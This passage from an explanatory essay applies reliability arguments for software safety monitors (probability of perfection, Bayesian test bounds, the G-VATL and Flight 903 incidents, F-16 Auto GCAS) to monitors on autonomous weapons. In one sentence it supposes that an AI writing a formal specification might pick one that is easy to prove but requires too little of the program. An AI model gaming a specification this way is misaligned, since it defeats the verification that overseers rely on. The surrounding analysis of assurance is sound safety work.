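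Rushby thinks careful work can bring the first two concerns down to about 1 in 10,000 each and the third to 1 in 100,000 or less. Together they come to about 2 in 10,000, roughly double his target.

This budget omits wrong requirements, which Rushby believes are the main source of failure in safety-critical systems. He leaves them out because a monitor's requirements should come directly from the safety case, the documented argument that the whole system is safe, so an error there would discredit much more than the monitor. That division is fair, but the error can still kill people. In Littlewood and Rushby's formula, it must be included in *C*, the probability of a shared cause. They suggested 1 in 100,000 for *C*, which seems optimistic for a weapon if *C* must cover the most common cause of failure.

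### Where verified software has failed

The best-known count of faults in verified software broadly supports Rushby's ranking of the tools, but not his order for the other two concerns. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca and colleagues examined three research systems that run across several computers and had machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or return wrong results. Eleven were in the unverified code that connected the proven part to the operating system and the network, where the proofs relied on false assumptions. Three were in specifications and two in verification tools. They found no bugs in the proven protocols.

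These programs were larger and more complicated than a monitor should be, and 16 bugs in three systems is too small and unusual a sample for estimating the probability of imperfection. But a monitor has the same kind of boundary, because it has to receive a position, load a map and send a signal to the trigger. A proof that covers only the comparison between position and map leaves out the kinds of places where Fonseca and colleagues found most of the bugs.

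A more recent survey, *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025), extracted 321 guarantees and 423 assumptions from 104 papers on the control, verification and runtime assurance of systems that combine software with physical machinery. According to the survey, a guarantee proved about a model applies to the real machine only if the assumptions connecting the two are true. Researchers often left assumptions about sensing and perception underspecified and rarely stated those about neural networks explicitly. An area monitor's guarantee, for example, might depend on the reported position always being within 20 metres of the true one, and jamming could make the error larger.

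AI is greatly reducing the work needed to produce proofs. In the 2000s, the proof of seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C, took roughly 20 person-years. By 2026, AI systems could write long machine-checked proofs with little human help, which makes it practical to verify more software. Developers don't need to trust the AI that wrote a proof if a trustworthy checker accepts it. Rushby described a similar arrangement in 2009, in which an untrusted program searches for a proof and a small trusted one checks each step. Developers could extend a monitor's proof to the code that loads the map, reads the clock and drives the trigger.

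On Rushby's figures, eliminating incompleteness would roughly halve the probability of imperfection, from about 2 in 10,000 to about 1 in 10,000. Most of what remained would come from the formal statement, which the checker takes as given. The checker can confirm that the program releases only inside the area as defined, but it has no independent description of what the commander meant or what the law allows. An AI may well find mistakes by proposing consequences of the statement, but people still have to decide whether each consequence is right. If the AI also writes the statement, reviewers should check that it hasn't chosen one that is easy to prove but requires too little of the program.

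### How far clean tests raise belief in perfection

Suppose an assessor believes with probability 0.7 that a monitor is perfect, and thinks that a faulty one would fail on a fraction *q* of demands. A perfect monitor is certain to pass *n* tests. A faulty one passes them all with probability (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup> if the tests are independent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

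P(perfect | *n* clean tests) = 0.7 / [0.7 + 0.3 × (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>]

If a faulty monitor would fail once in 1,000 demands, it has only a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests, so passing them all raises the assessor's belief that the monitor is perfect to about 0.98. If it would fail only once in 100,000 demands, it has a 97% chance of passing, and that belief rises only to about 0.71. Reducing the probability of imperfection to 1 in 100, the least demanding end of Littlewood and Rushby's range, takes about 3,750 tests without a failure for the more frequent fault and about 375,000 for the rarer one.

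The two-channel bound treats a fault this rare the same as a common one, because it assumes that an imperfect monitor fails whenever the targeting software does. That assumption is a sensible precaution for a weapon, since the unusual conditions that trigger the fault may also make the targeting software fail, and an enemy who discovers them can try to recreate them.

Leaving aside mechanisms shared by the monitor and the system it monitors, Littlewood and Rushby bound the rate of false interventions by the probability that the monitor is imperfect multiplied by the rate at which an imperfect monitor would intervene wrongly. Where false interventions have serious consequences, they suggest that the probability of imperfection might need to be as low as 1 in a million. If testing supports a rate of about 1 in 1,000 for wrong interventions by an imperfect monitor, the probability of imperfection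 can also be about 1 in 1,000.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

The calculation above used a single value of *q*, which a real assessor would not know. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced an approach to this problem now called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the few beliefs they will defend. Analysts then consider every prior distribution (a full set of starting beliefs about the failure rate) that fits those statements, and report the result from the least favourable one.

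Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015), in *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, applied this to perfection. Their assessor states two beliefs: that the software is perfect with probability θ, and that its failure rate is worse than some value *y* with probability *x*. The least favourable prior puts *x* exactly at *y*. It puts all the remaining probability on failure rates so close to zero that no feasible test could reveal them. After *n* clean tests, the belief in perfection is at least

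θ / [1 − *x* + *x*(1 − *y*)<sup>*n*</sup>]

Suppose an assessor gives a probability of 0.7 that the monitor is perfect and 0.2 that its failure rate is worse than 1 in 1,000. After 3,000 clean tests, the guaranteed belief in perfection is about 0.86, and further clean tests can never raise it above 0.875. If the assessor will defend only the 0.7, the guaranteed belief stays at 0.7 however many tests the monitor passes. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, 100,000 clean tests raise a belief of 0.9 only to 0.947.

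Zhao and colleagues found this disappointing and asked whether any reasonable person would hold the least favourable prior. They argue that an assessor would not usually assign a lump of probability to one exact non-zero failure rate, or think that imperfect software is probably either nearly flawless or nearly useless. When they allowed only smooth, single-peaked distributions from one mathematical family, the figure rose from 0.947 to 0.9992. The choice of shape mattered more than the 100,000 tests. They insist that assessors must rule out shapes before seeing the test results, and they do not claim that their numbers are realistic. A regulator given a figure like 0.9992 should ask how the assessor justified the shape of the distribution.

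A more limited claim gains much more from the same tests. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, consider the probability that software will handle its next *m* demands. Their formula can be applied to a monitor about which the assessor believes only that it is perfect with probability 0.7. After 3,000 clean tests, the worst-case figures are:

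| Future demands | Minimum probability of handling them all |
|---|---|
| Next 100 | 99.5% |
| Next 3,000 | 91% |
| All, without limit | 70% |

A short trial deployment is therefore much easier to justify than approval for a weapon's whole service life. However, if every drone in a fleet carries the same monitor, the 100 demands cover the whole fleet, which could use them up in a day.

Salako and Muhammad also show how many more tests a cautious assessor needs. If an assessor starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, 4,602 clean tests support 99% confidence that the next 46 demands will be free of failures. An assessor who commits to only a few features of that starting belief needs about 39,000 to 47,000 for the same confidence. A single failed test rules out any claim of perfection, and if the developers carry on, the totals rise to 9,229 and about 52,000 to 63,000, respectively.

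### When the tests are not independent

All these calculations assume that the tests are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2024) allows for doubt about this assumption. Its model adds the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. If this is higher than the overall failure rate, the tests are positively correlated. In the extreme case, the tests either all succeed or all fail, so successes after the first add no evidence. A monitor's tests could be correlated in a similar way if one script generates all the test maps and never draws an area with a hole in it, or if the program that marks the results overlooks a type of error.

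Their nuclear example concerns reactor protection software that an assessor is 70% confident has no faults. The assessor wants to show that it fails on no more than 1 demand in 10,000. If the tests are certainly independent, clean results raise confidence in that claim towards 100%. If the assessor gives a probability φ to positive correlation, the worst-case confidence can never exceed

0.7 / (0.7 + 0.9999 × φ)

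A 5% doubt about independence therefore limits confidence to about 93%, and a 10% doubt limits it to about 87.5%. A 30% doubt equals the doubt about the software, and confidence stays at about 70% however many tests the software passes.

Testing is less reassuring for software that cannot be perfect, which surely includes learned targeting systems. Salako and Zhao show that further clean tests can eventually reduce an assessor's worst-case confidence in such software. A long enough clean run is improbable even at a very low failure rate, but a clean run of any length is unsurprising if the tests cannot expose the fault. In one of their examples, software passes 100,000 tests. If the tests are independent, the assessor can be 99% confident that it fails less often than about once in 21,000 demands. If the assessor has even a 0.35% doubt about independence, that 99% confidence bound weakens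 to once in 10 demands.

The claim that a monitor may be perfect has a practical advantage, because tests that find no failures can never count against it. But to make full use of those tests, developers have to show that the tests could have exposed a fault. One way is to plant known faults in copies of the monitor and see whether the tests find them.

### Similar products and early use

Developers of critical systems often argue that regulators should trust their new product because their earlier ones worked. *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) expresses this argument mathematically. The probability of imperfection describes a development process, so the most direct evidence would be how many of its products were perfect, but nobody can observe this directly. Assessors know at most that a product has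 worked for a long time without failing.

In a deliberately simple version of the model, every product is either perfect or fails once in 1,000 demands. An assessor starts with a 5% doubt that the process produces perfect software at least 90% of the time. If 10 earlier products have each passed 10,000 tests, the doubt falls to about 2%. With 50 such products, it falls to about 0.05%. Testing the original 10 products a hundred times longer makes almost no difference, because 10,000 tests would already have exposed nearly any product that fails once in 1,000 demands.

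Stronger claims are much harder to support. Suppose the assessor starts with a 10% doubt that the process produces perfect software at least 99% of the time, which matches the 1 in 100 chance of imperfection at the weak end of Littlewood and Rushby's range. Fifty clean products reduce this doubt only to about 5%. Few developers are likely to have 50 comparable monitors with well-documented histories. Switching to AI-written code also changes a team's process, which makes its older products weaker evidence.

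A monitor's own service record can help too. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, note that "proven-in-use" arguments arise in the certification and licensing of many critical systems. These arguments matter because an assessment made before use may be wrong, as Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, illustrate with the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima. Strigini (2025) gives the example of newly certified airliner types, supposing that 90% have an accident on no more than 1 flight in 10 million, but 10% have one on 1 flight in 100. A passenger on a new type then faces an accident risk of about 1 in 1,000. Almost all of that risk comes from the 10% chance that the type is a bad one, so making the good types safer would hardly change it. Safe operation under close monitoring reduces that doubt, because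 a type that has an accident on 1 flight in 100 would soon have one.

The 2021 paper *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* develops this approach for self-driving cars, in which limited early operation may justify wider use later. An armed force could restrict a new monitor to a few drones in an empty area of sea. The approach depends on people noticing failures. Operators know at once when a reactor fails to shut down, but when a monitor wrongly allows a strike 200 metres outside the permitted area, the only sign may be a crater. The failure will go unrecorded unless somebody compares the crater's position with the map.

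## Two airliner incidents in which monitors checked the wrong thing

A reactor protection system does nothing until a fault occurs, and then either channel can shut the reactor down. Many safety monitors instead watch a component that runs all the time. A fuel computer, for example, controls an aircraft's fuel system throughout the flight. If that control becomes unsafe, its monitor raises an alarm and other systems ignore the computer's output. The monitor can stop a wrong action this way, but it cannot do the computer's job, so a spare computer or the crew has to take over.

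Aviation guidelines already suggest that a component built to the third-highest level of assurance can form part of a system that meets the highest level, if a monitor built to the highest level checks it. Littlewood and Rushby extended their two-channel argument to cover such systems. Because the component runs continuously, they count failures per hour instead of per demand.

### A bound for each kind of error

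Call the main component A and the monitor B. If B misses a dangerous failure of A, B must be imperfect, so the reasoning used for the reactor gives

missed interventions per hour ≤ *M*<sub>1</sub> + *F*<sub>A</sub> × *P*<sub>B1</sub>

*F*<sub>A</sub> is the rate at which A fails dangerously, and *P*<sub>B1</sub> is the probability that B is imperfect at catching such failures. *M*<sub>1</sub> is the rate of missed interventions caused by something A and B share, such as a sensor.

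The bound on false interventions is the product given earlier plus a term for shared mechanisms, *M*<sub>2</sub>:

false interventions per hour ≤ *M*<sub>2</sub> + *F*<sub>B2</sub> × *P*<sub>B2</sub>

*P*<sub>B2</sub> is the probability that B has a fault that can make it intervene wrongly, and *F*<sub>B2</sub> is how often it would do so if it had one. A's failure rate does not appear, because only the monitor can intervene. False interventions are therefore a new risk from the monitor. They also have many more opportunities to occur than missed interventions, which require a rare failure of A. A monitor that runs several times a second could intervene wrongly at almost any moment of a normal flight.

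If *c*<sub>1</sub> is the cost of a missed intervention and *c*<sub>2</sub> the cost of a false one, then

risk per hour ≤ *c*<sub>1</sub> × (*M*<sub>1</sub> + *F*<sub>A</sub> × *P*<sub>B1</sub>) + *c*<sub>2</sub> × (*M*<sub>2</sub> + *F*<sub>B2</sub> × *P*<sub>B2</sub>)

Suppose that A fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours, that an imperfect B would intervene wrongly once in 1,000 hours, and that both probabilities of imperfection are 1 in 1,000. Let each shared rate be 1 in 10 million hours. The bounds are then one missed intervention in 5 million hours and one false intervention in about 900,000 hours. If a false intervention is a hundredth as harmful as a missed one, false interventions contribute about 5% of the total risk. If the two are equally harmful, false interventions contribute about 85%.

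The reactor bound included *C*, the probability of a shared cause, which set a floor for the bound and also covered misread requirements. These formulas have no equivalent. Littlewood and Rushby argue that assessors can judge a monitor and the component it watches independently, because a simple check on a safety property is so different from that component. If so, *M*<sub>1</sub> and *M*<sub>2</sub> have to cover only shared machinery, which good design can keep rare. Their first example gives some reason to doubt this argument.

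### G-VATL: a low-fuel warning that the aircraft discarded

On 8 February 2005 a Virgin Atlantic Airbus A340-600, registration G-VATL, was flying from Hong Kong to London with 311 people on board when one of its four engines lost power in Dutch airspace. A few minutes later a second engine began to fail. The commander opened valves that let the engines share fuel, and the second engine recovered. The crew diverted to Amsterdam and landed safely on three engines. They had more than 25,000 kg of fuel left when they declared the emergency.

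Most of this fuel was in tanks that could not feed the failing engines directly. Each engine draws from its own inner wing tank, and two fuel computers refill the inner tanks from other tanks. Each computer scores its own health, and the one with the better score takes control. According to the official British account, Barnett's (2007) *Report on the incident to Airbus A340-642, registration G-VATL*, automatic transfers stopped at 19:34, almost eight hours before the engine lost power. The computer in control had lost the outputs that operated the pumps and valves and those that carried its warnings to the flight warning computers, which alert the crew. It probably stayed in control because the other computer had a lower health score. Investigators never found out why the outputs failed, and both computers later passed bench tests.

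The crew should have received at least five warnings:

| Time (UTC) | Condition that should have triggered a warning |
|---|---|
| 19:41 | Fuel not moving from the centre tank to the inner tank for engine 1 |
| 21:14 | The same fault, with the inner tank now below 14,000 kg |
| 01:28 | Fuel not moving forward from the trim tank |
| 02:28 | Fuel not moving from the outer wing tanks |
| 02:58 | Less than 1,000 kg left in the inner tank |

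All five depended on the computer whose outputs had failed. A processor inside that computer should have detected that the low-fuel warning was missing and shut the computer down, but a programming error prevented it from doing so.

The aircraft also had a simpler backup. Separate units sensed the fuel level and sent their own low-fuel signal when the tank held between 704 and 840 kg. At the rate the engine was burning fuel, this would have been 21 to 25 minutes before the tank ran dry. But the flight warning computers were programmed to ignore the signal unless both fuel computers had failed, and one was still sending data.

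Littlewood and Rushby suggest a plausible reason for this rule. A working fuel computer has more sensor data and can estimate fuel levels more accurately, so ignoring the backup would prevent false alarms. If so, the designers reduced false interventions by making the backup depend on the computers it was supposed to back up, which increased *M*<sub>1</sub>. In the example above, raising *M*<sub>1</sub> to 1 in 100,000 hours makes the bound on missed interventions about fifty times worse, and even a perfect monitor would hardly improve it.

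Littlewood and Rushby trace the failure to a mistaken idea of how to assess a fuel computer's health, which affected the requirements for both the fuel computers and the warning computers. In the reactor formula, *C* covered shared requirements errors like this one, so leaving *C* out looks optimistic. They reply that the A340's design was unsuitable. That seems right, but airlines were flying the aircraft with that design, and an assessor could easily have accepted a low value for *M*<sub>1</sub>.

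They also criticise the choice of property, because low fuel in an engine's tank is a late and unreliable sign that the fuel system has malfunctioned. They would monitor how fuel is distributed among the tanks, which could raise an alarm much earlier and would rarely raise a false one. But Barnett's timeline suggests that a better property would not have been enough. The transfer warnings already came close to checking distribution, but the crew never saw them because the computer that had to send them had failed. Airbus instead gave the backup its own path to the crew, with new wiring and software that let either source trigger the low-fuel warning. The European aviation regulator's *Airworthiness Directive* (EASA, 2006) addressed modifications to both the fuel control system and the flight warning computers.

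American regulators had foreseen this danger in 1987, when they proposed requiring an independent low-fuel alert for any tank that should not normally run dry. They considered a total-fuel alert inadequate because one engine's tank could empty while plenty of fuel remained elsewhere. They withdrew the proposal in 2002. On G-VATL, total fuel stayed as expected all night, and the crew displayed the fuel page six times without noticing that the transfers had stopped.

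False alarms had also made faults in these computers seem routine. Crews could expect a fuel-computer fault message on about half their flights, usually because the clocks of two cross-checking processors had drifted apart. Maintenance staff largely ignored the messages. Barnett does not think this defect alone caused the incident, but people learn to disregard a monitor that often intervenes without good reason.

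### Flight 903: a real roll that the software treated as bad data

American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, was flying from Boston to Miami on 12 May 1997. It levelled off at 16,000 feet with its automatic throttle disengaged, although both pilots said it was on. The aircraft slowed and stalled. It banked to 56 degrees, then pitched, yawed and rolled for about 34 seconds before the crew regained control at about 13,000 feet, according to Aviation Safety Network. One passenger was seriously injured. The US National Transportation Safety Board (1997) attributed the accident to the crew's failure to maintain airspeed and to recover properly from the stall.

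During the upset, the pilots' main flight and navigation displays went blank except for a diagonal line. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1998) explains that the computers generating the displays also checked their data for implausible changes. If the roll angle changed by more than 40 degrees a second, the software treated the data as possibly faulty, and the computer reset and tested itself for several seconds. Flight recorder data confirmed that the aircraft had rolled faster than that. The first officer said the displays went blank "when the situation was at its gravest", and the captain said they were gone for two to three seconds, which left only the standby instruments.

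(Littlewood and Rushby describe a reset of an avionics bus, which carries data between computers, but the NTSB's letter places the reset in the display computers. This does not change their argument.)

The roll rate exceeded the limit that the monitor checked, 40 degrees a second, so Littlewood and Rushby call the reset "inappropriate" rather than "incorrect". Engineers could have proved that the software implemented this rule correctly, and the pilots would still have lost their displays.

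The NTSB asked for new software that would not reset the displays during an upset. Four years later, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Model A300 B4-600, B4-600R, and F4-600R* (2002) proposed replacing the display computers on 142 American aircraft within three years, at about $710 each. The FAA cited one incident, on an unnamed flight, in which all four displays lost their data during violent manoeuvring. The proposal became a binding directive, as Avionews' *FAA AD on Airbus Model A300 B4-600, B4-600R, and F4-600R* records.

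Flight 903's rudder limiter, another protective device, had a related weakness. It restricts how far the rudder can move as airspeed increases, because large movements at high speed can overload the tail. According to the NTSB's *Previous Safety Recommendations Related to the Circumstances of the Flight 903 Accident* (2022), the limiter could keep up with speed changes of about 2.4 knots a second in the relevant range. During the upset, the speed rose by as much as 10 knots a second. The rudder could exceed its limit for about 20 seconds, and it twice did so by about 8 degrees. Tests also showed that pressing hard on a pedal could slow or stop the limiter. The limiter worked in ordinary flight but could fall behind during an upset, when rapid speed changes and large rudder movements are more likely to occur together.

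### Why fidelity is not part of perfection

The accuracy of the 40-degree rule depended on how often a high apparent roll rate meant faulty data. Suppose that across a fleet, bad data produce such a reading ten times as often as real rolls do. Ten of every eleven alarms would then be correct, but the alarm would still be false every time an aircraft with healthy sensors really rolled that fast.

Perfection does not vary from one situation to the next, so Littlewood and Rushby can multiply the two figures in their bounds. They treat fidelity as a matter of reliability because it changes with the situation and depends on imperfect sensors. Estimating it for a weapon therefore requires trials that represent combat, which the claim of perfection was meant to avoid.

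The property a monitor checks can also be a poor indicator of danger in the same conditions that make the main component fail. Smoke, for example, might cause targeting software to misidentify a vehicle and also distort the readings of the heat sensor that the monitor uses to check the identification. The two errors would then not be independent, so assessors could not multiply their rates, just as they cannot multiply the failure rates of two ordinary channels. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that there is little point in demanding a high probability of perfection from a monitor that checks a poor indicator of danger.

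### How far a safety case can supply the right property

Littlewood and Rushby would fix this by taking the monitored properties from the safety case. A monitor that checked the main software's detailed requirements would repeat any errors in them. A safety case instead states conditions that must remain true, such as an acceptable distribution of fuel. It also lets designers weigh fidelity, the probability of imperfection and the consequences of each error together. They might change a threshold or choose a milder response, such as marking data as doubtful instead of blanking the screen.

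This works well for fuel because engineers can specify a safe distribution in kilograms, sensors can measure it, and the main harm of a false alarm is the time pilots spend on a checklist. For Flight 903, Littlewood and Rushby doubt that anyone could have built a higher-fidelity monitor with the data available to that subsystem. They conclude that a monitor was probably the wrong design and suggest larger changes, such as a fault-tolerant bus, extra digits that reveal corrupted data, or better ways of combining sensor readings.

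The safety case for an autonomous weapon would presumably include the condition "the weapon does not attack a person it may not attack". This describes the danger exactly, but no sensor can measure whether the condition is met. The law of war protects civilians unless they are taking a direct part in the fighting, and it protects soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Designers would have to substitute something a camera can detect, such as a rifle or a uniform. But a shepherd may carry a rifle, and a soldier who surrenders is still in uniform. A monitor that allows attacks only on people holding rifles could apply its rule perfectly and still let the weapon kill the shepherd.

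Stricter rules would prevent some of these deaths. A monitor that required a rifle, a uniform and movement towards friendly troops would block the attack on the shepherd, but it would also block attacks on many enemy fighters. Its fidelity would still vary from place to place, because a uniform might be a good indicator against a regular army in open country but a poor one in a town where fighters wear ordinary clothes. Rules about aircraft can go wrong in the same way. In the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, a rule applied as written matched the wrong aircraft.

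A safety case can still provide some properties that a simple monitor can check, such as a permitted area, a time limit or a maximum number of releases. For a person's legal status, Littlewood and Rushby's reasoning about Flight 903 seems to lead to the same conclusion, that a simple monitor is probably the wrong design because nothing it can measure corresponds closely enough to the danger and its errors can be very harmful. Designers would need to make a larger change, such as restricting the weapon's targets to warships on the open sea or requiring a human to approve every attack on a person.

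## Collision avoidance on the F-16 and AI pilots on the X-62A

It is much easier to check whether an aircraft is about to hit the ground than whether a person is a lawful target. The aircraft can measure its own position and speed, and a stored map gives the height of the terrain. Since 2014, American F-16 fighters have carried a monitor that makes this check and can take control from the pilot.

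In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity (9g). Hobbs and colleagues recount that the aircraft dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor yelled over the radio for the student to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the aircraft level and pulled it up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

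Auto GCAS is an example of the simplex architecture, in which an unproven main controller (in this case, the student) has control until a monitor switches control to a trusted backup.

### When the backup has to take over

A monitor must act before the aircraft breaks a safety limit, because by then the backup may be unable to help. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish allowed states from recoverable ones. A state describes where the vehicle is and how it is moving. It is allowed if it satisfies the safety limits now, and recoverable if the backup, starting from there, can keep the vehicle within those limits indefinitely.

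Their simplest example is a car driving towards a wall. Every state in which the car has not yet hit the wall is allowed. If the car is at distance *d*, moves at speed *v* and can brake at a rate *a*, it needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop, so its state is recoverable only if

*v*² ≤ 2*ad*

Suppose the car is 50 metres from the wall, travelling at 28 metres per second, and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. It needs 49 metres to stop, so it can still stop in time. But if the monitor checks ten times a second and the car holds its speed, the car will be only 47.2 metres away at the next check and will still need 49 metres to stop, so the monitor has to brake now.

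A simplex system repeats the same steps many times a second:

1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state that this command would produce by the next check.
3. The monitor tests whether the backup could still recover from that state.
4. If it could, the command goes through unchanged. If not, the backup takes over.
5. The main controller regains control when some release condition holds, such as a course clear of obstacles.

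A car that starts in a recoverable state will stay in recoverable states, whatever the main controller proposes. This guarantee would fail if the monitor assumed a braking deceleration that was too high. On a wet road that allowed a deceleration of only 4 metres per second squared, the car would need 98 metres to stop, but the monitor would have let it come within 50 metres of an obstacle.

Engineers can work out a car's recoverable states in advance, but the calculation is usually too complicated for a jet over mountains. The jet's monitor therefore simulates the backup's manoeuvre from the current state and checks the path. The path has to end in a state that is safe indefinitely, such as a standstill for a car or a circling pattern for an aeroplane. Long simulations are less reliable because small errors in the starting state or the model grow with time.

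### Small corrections and unproven backups

Switching to a backup can be abrupt, like a driver who only ever brakes at full force. Another kind of filter, which Hobbs and colleagues call active set invariance filtering, looks for the safe command closest to the one proposed:

minimise ‖*u*<sub>act</sub> − *u*<sub>des</sub>‖, over all commands that keep the system recoverable

In the car, this filter would ease off the accelerator as the wall came closer. The ride would be smoother, and the filter would restrict the main controller less. But the filter needs more computing power, and engineers have to verify a program that solves an optimisation problem many times a second.

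Small corrections suit steering but could be dangerous for weapon release. If targeting software chooses an aim point 10 metres outside the permitted area, the smallest correction moves it to the nearest point inside, where there may be a house that nobody has considered as a target. A monitor on a weapon should generally block the release instead of correcting the aim point.

In the classic simplex design, engineers must prove in advance that the backup is safe, which is hard when the backup has to steer one jet around several others. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove this requirement by checking the backup's plan while the system is running. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, meaning machinery under software control.)

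In this design, the main controller proposes a command, and an unproven planner extends it into a full sequence of commands that should end in a safe state. A trusted checker simulates the sequence under every disturbance the model allows. If the system stays within its limits throughout, the checker stores the sequence as the current plan and carries out its first command. If the sequence fails or the check takes too long, the checker discards it and carries out the next command from the stored plan.

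The safety proof is short. The system starts with a safe plan, and at each step it either continues that plan or replaces it with another that has passed the check. It therefore always has a safe plan, even if the main controller and the planner are both wrong. In simulations of F-16s crossing a circle, two aircraft collided when neural networks flew them without the checker. With the checker, 15 aircraft crossed and stayed 1,500 feet apart.

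A checker that rejected every new plan would also satisfy this theorem, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second theorem about false interventions. It shows that the main controller keeps full control if all its commands are recoverable, the planner always finds a safe sequence when one exists, and the checker accepts every safe sequence. Real planners will miss some safe sequences and real checkers will reject some, so some false interventions are likely.

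The design lets engineers use a learned backup, but it does not reduce the total trust they need. They must now trust a checker that simulates flight in real time, and the model it uses. Littlewood and Rushby's claim of perfection is easier to defend for a program that compares two numbers than for one that predicts the paths of 15 jets.

### How Auto GCAS predicts a crash

Auto GCAS avoids most of this complexity because its backup on the F-16 has only one manoeuvre, which is to roll the wings level and then pull up at 5g. The monitor repeatedly simulates this manoeuvre and compares the path with a digital terrain map plus a safety buffer. If the path touches the buffered terrain, the system flies the manoeuvre and hands control back as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground. Engineers could verify a single manoeuvre thoroughly before anyone relied on it, and pilots recognised it from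 their training. A related system that avoids other aircraft evaluates nine manoeuvres.

Earlier systems used altitude as the trigger, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. A fixed altitude works badly for fighters, because a height that is safe in a shallow descent may be too low in a fast, steep dive. Auto GCAS instead calculates how much time is left.

To choose the threshold, researchers in 1995 asked pilots to fly toward the ground at many angles and speeds and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. Hobbs and colleagues define the time available as zero at the point where an immediate recovery would just scrape the ground. Based on the study, designers adopted a criterion of 1.5 seconds. An alert pilot would already have pulled up by then, so a recovery that starts with less time left should not interfere with the pilot. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the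 designers set the system to activate with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds left.

The designers ranked their aims, and preventing collisions came last:

1. Do no harm. The system must not put the aircraft into an uncontrollable state, and must not activate during aerial refuelling, at too low a speed or when a subsystem it needs has failed. The pilot can interrupt a recovery.
2. Do not interfere. The system must not activate during landings, and the pilot can switch it off or choose a mode with smaller buffers for low flying.
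3. Prevent collisions.

In effect, the designers accepted some missed interventions to keep false ones very rare. An aircraft that is too slow for the manoeuvre may hit the ground without Auto GCAS intervening, but a sudden 5g pull during refuelling could destroy two aircraft.

The ranking also reflects how pilots behave. One pilot told researchers that a single false "fly-up", a recovery with no collision ahead, would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. The risk formula for airliner monitors added the risks from missed and false interventions as separate terms. On the F-16 the two are connected, because after one false intervention a pilot could fly without protection for months.

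The same could happen with weapons, because soldiers under fire would have a strong reason to disable a monitor that often blocked good shots. Stopping an uncrewed vehicle can also be harmful. A drone boat that cuts its engines after a false alarm may be fine in open water, but in a shipping lane it is an obstacle that cannot get out of the way.

### The count of saves and the known gaps

The official number of F-16s saved by automatic ground collision avoidance has not changed since 2022. That year, the US Air Force Safety Center credited the system with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022). Castrejon's *AFRL researcher impacts community with runtime assurance* (2023) gives the Air Force Research Laboratory's figure of 13 lives and 12 aircraft saved. *1 Sec to Live* (2025), a notice from the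 Federal Aviation Administration's safety team (FAASTeam), again lists 12 F-16s.

On 2 December 2026, NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) quoted the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch as saying the ground collision avoidance system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. There may have been no further saves in four years, or people may be repeating an old figure.

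Counting a save also requires judging what would have happened without the system. That is easy when the pilot was unconscious in a dive, but a disoriented pilot might have recovered in time. Still, 12 saved aircraft are strong evidence that the system works in the conditions it was built for. Israel is buying it for its F-16s for tens of millions of dollars, and the US Navy will begin installing it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

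The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to pilots flying a controllable aircraft into the ground, and estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these. Together, these figures imply that the system could prevent about 74% of all F-16 deaths, though presumably only when it is working and switched on.

Auto GCAS needs accurate navigation data, a good terrain map and electrical power. In 2023 an F-16 in South Korea lost some of its electrical power 11 seconds after take-off. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the inertial navigation system and Auto GCAS were among the essential systems that failed within 30 seconds, and the aircraft crashed. Investigators could not determine what caused the power loss.

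In December of that year, another F-16 lost its main flight and navigation instruments in dense cloud about 13 minutes after take-off. According to Air Education and Training Command's *Navigation system failure, severe weather, spatial disorientation lead to F-16C crash*, the pilot relied on a standby instrument that gave readings that conflicted with other instruments, became disoriented and crashed. Auto GCAS needs data on the aircraft's orientation, so it probably could not have helped.

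Switching the system off is better than letting it keep working from its last good data. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a system with faulty navigation might roll the aircraft upside down and "pull up" into the ground. But switching off means that one fault can endanger the pilot and remove the monitor at the same moment. The term *C* in Littlewood and Rushby's reactor formula covers this kind of shared cause.

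### Learned software in the cockpit of the X-62A

On the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16, software flies the aircraft and a human is the backup. The work began with simulated dogfights. In a 2020 competition, the winning program beat an Air Force F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator built by Johns Hopkins APL, a research laboratory. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, then moved the work to the real aircraft, and software trained by machine learning began flying it in December 2022.

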